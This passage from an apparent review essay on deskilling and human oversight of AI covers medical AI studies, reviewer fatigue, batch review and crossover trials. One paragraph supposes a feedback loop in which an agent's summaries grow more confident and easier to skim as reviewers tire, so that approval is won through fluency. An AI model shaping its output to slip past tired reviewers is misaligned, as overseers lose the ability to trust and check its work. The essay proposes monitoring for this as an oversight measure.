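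| Role separation | The reviewer does not benefit when the agent's output goes through | Mitchell and colleagues report no trial with AI agents |

Van de Sande and colleagues want doctors to have deliberate practice with the AI off. The Polish result on rotation suggests that turning it off on some days may not be enough. Deliberate practice could work better if a colleague reviewed the recordings and showed each doctor what she had missed, but neither the Polish nor the Norwegian study tested that.

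*Designing Against Deskilling (2026)* reports that metacognitive feedback, which prompts people to notice how they are thinking, made them delegate less of their thinking to an AI assistant. This is encouraging, but delegating less does not necessarily mean that their unaided skill improved.

Mitchell and colleagues describe two of their monitoring ideas as new. One would track whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. The other would track whether an agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewer tires. The second responds to a feedback loop they consider possible, in which tired reviewers approve fluent summaries, developers treat the approvals as a sign of quality, and training then produces more fluent summaries. They present no test of either idea, and they acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance that employers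 could misuse. Reviewers who know the system counts their questions might also ask pointless ones.

They also suggest batch review, whose effect depends heavily on how it is done. An agent would finish a logical unit of work and show all the changes together, which could help a programmer see how they fit. Cigna's doctors also reviewed in batches, but each batch contained claims from unrelated patients, and grouping them mainly made them quicker to sign.

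Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each person works both with and without AI in a random order. To test an AI that writes menus of options, a company could ask its managers to draft plans for several realistic problems without help. It could then give half of them the AI for a year before having all of them draft plans unaided again. Judges who did not know who had used the AI would rate the plans and count how many different approaches each manager had considered. If the managers with AI fell behind, the company could give some of them regular unaided practice and see whether they caught up.
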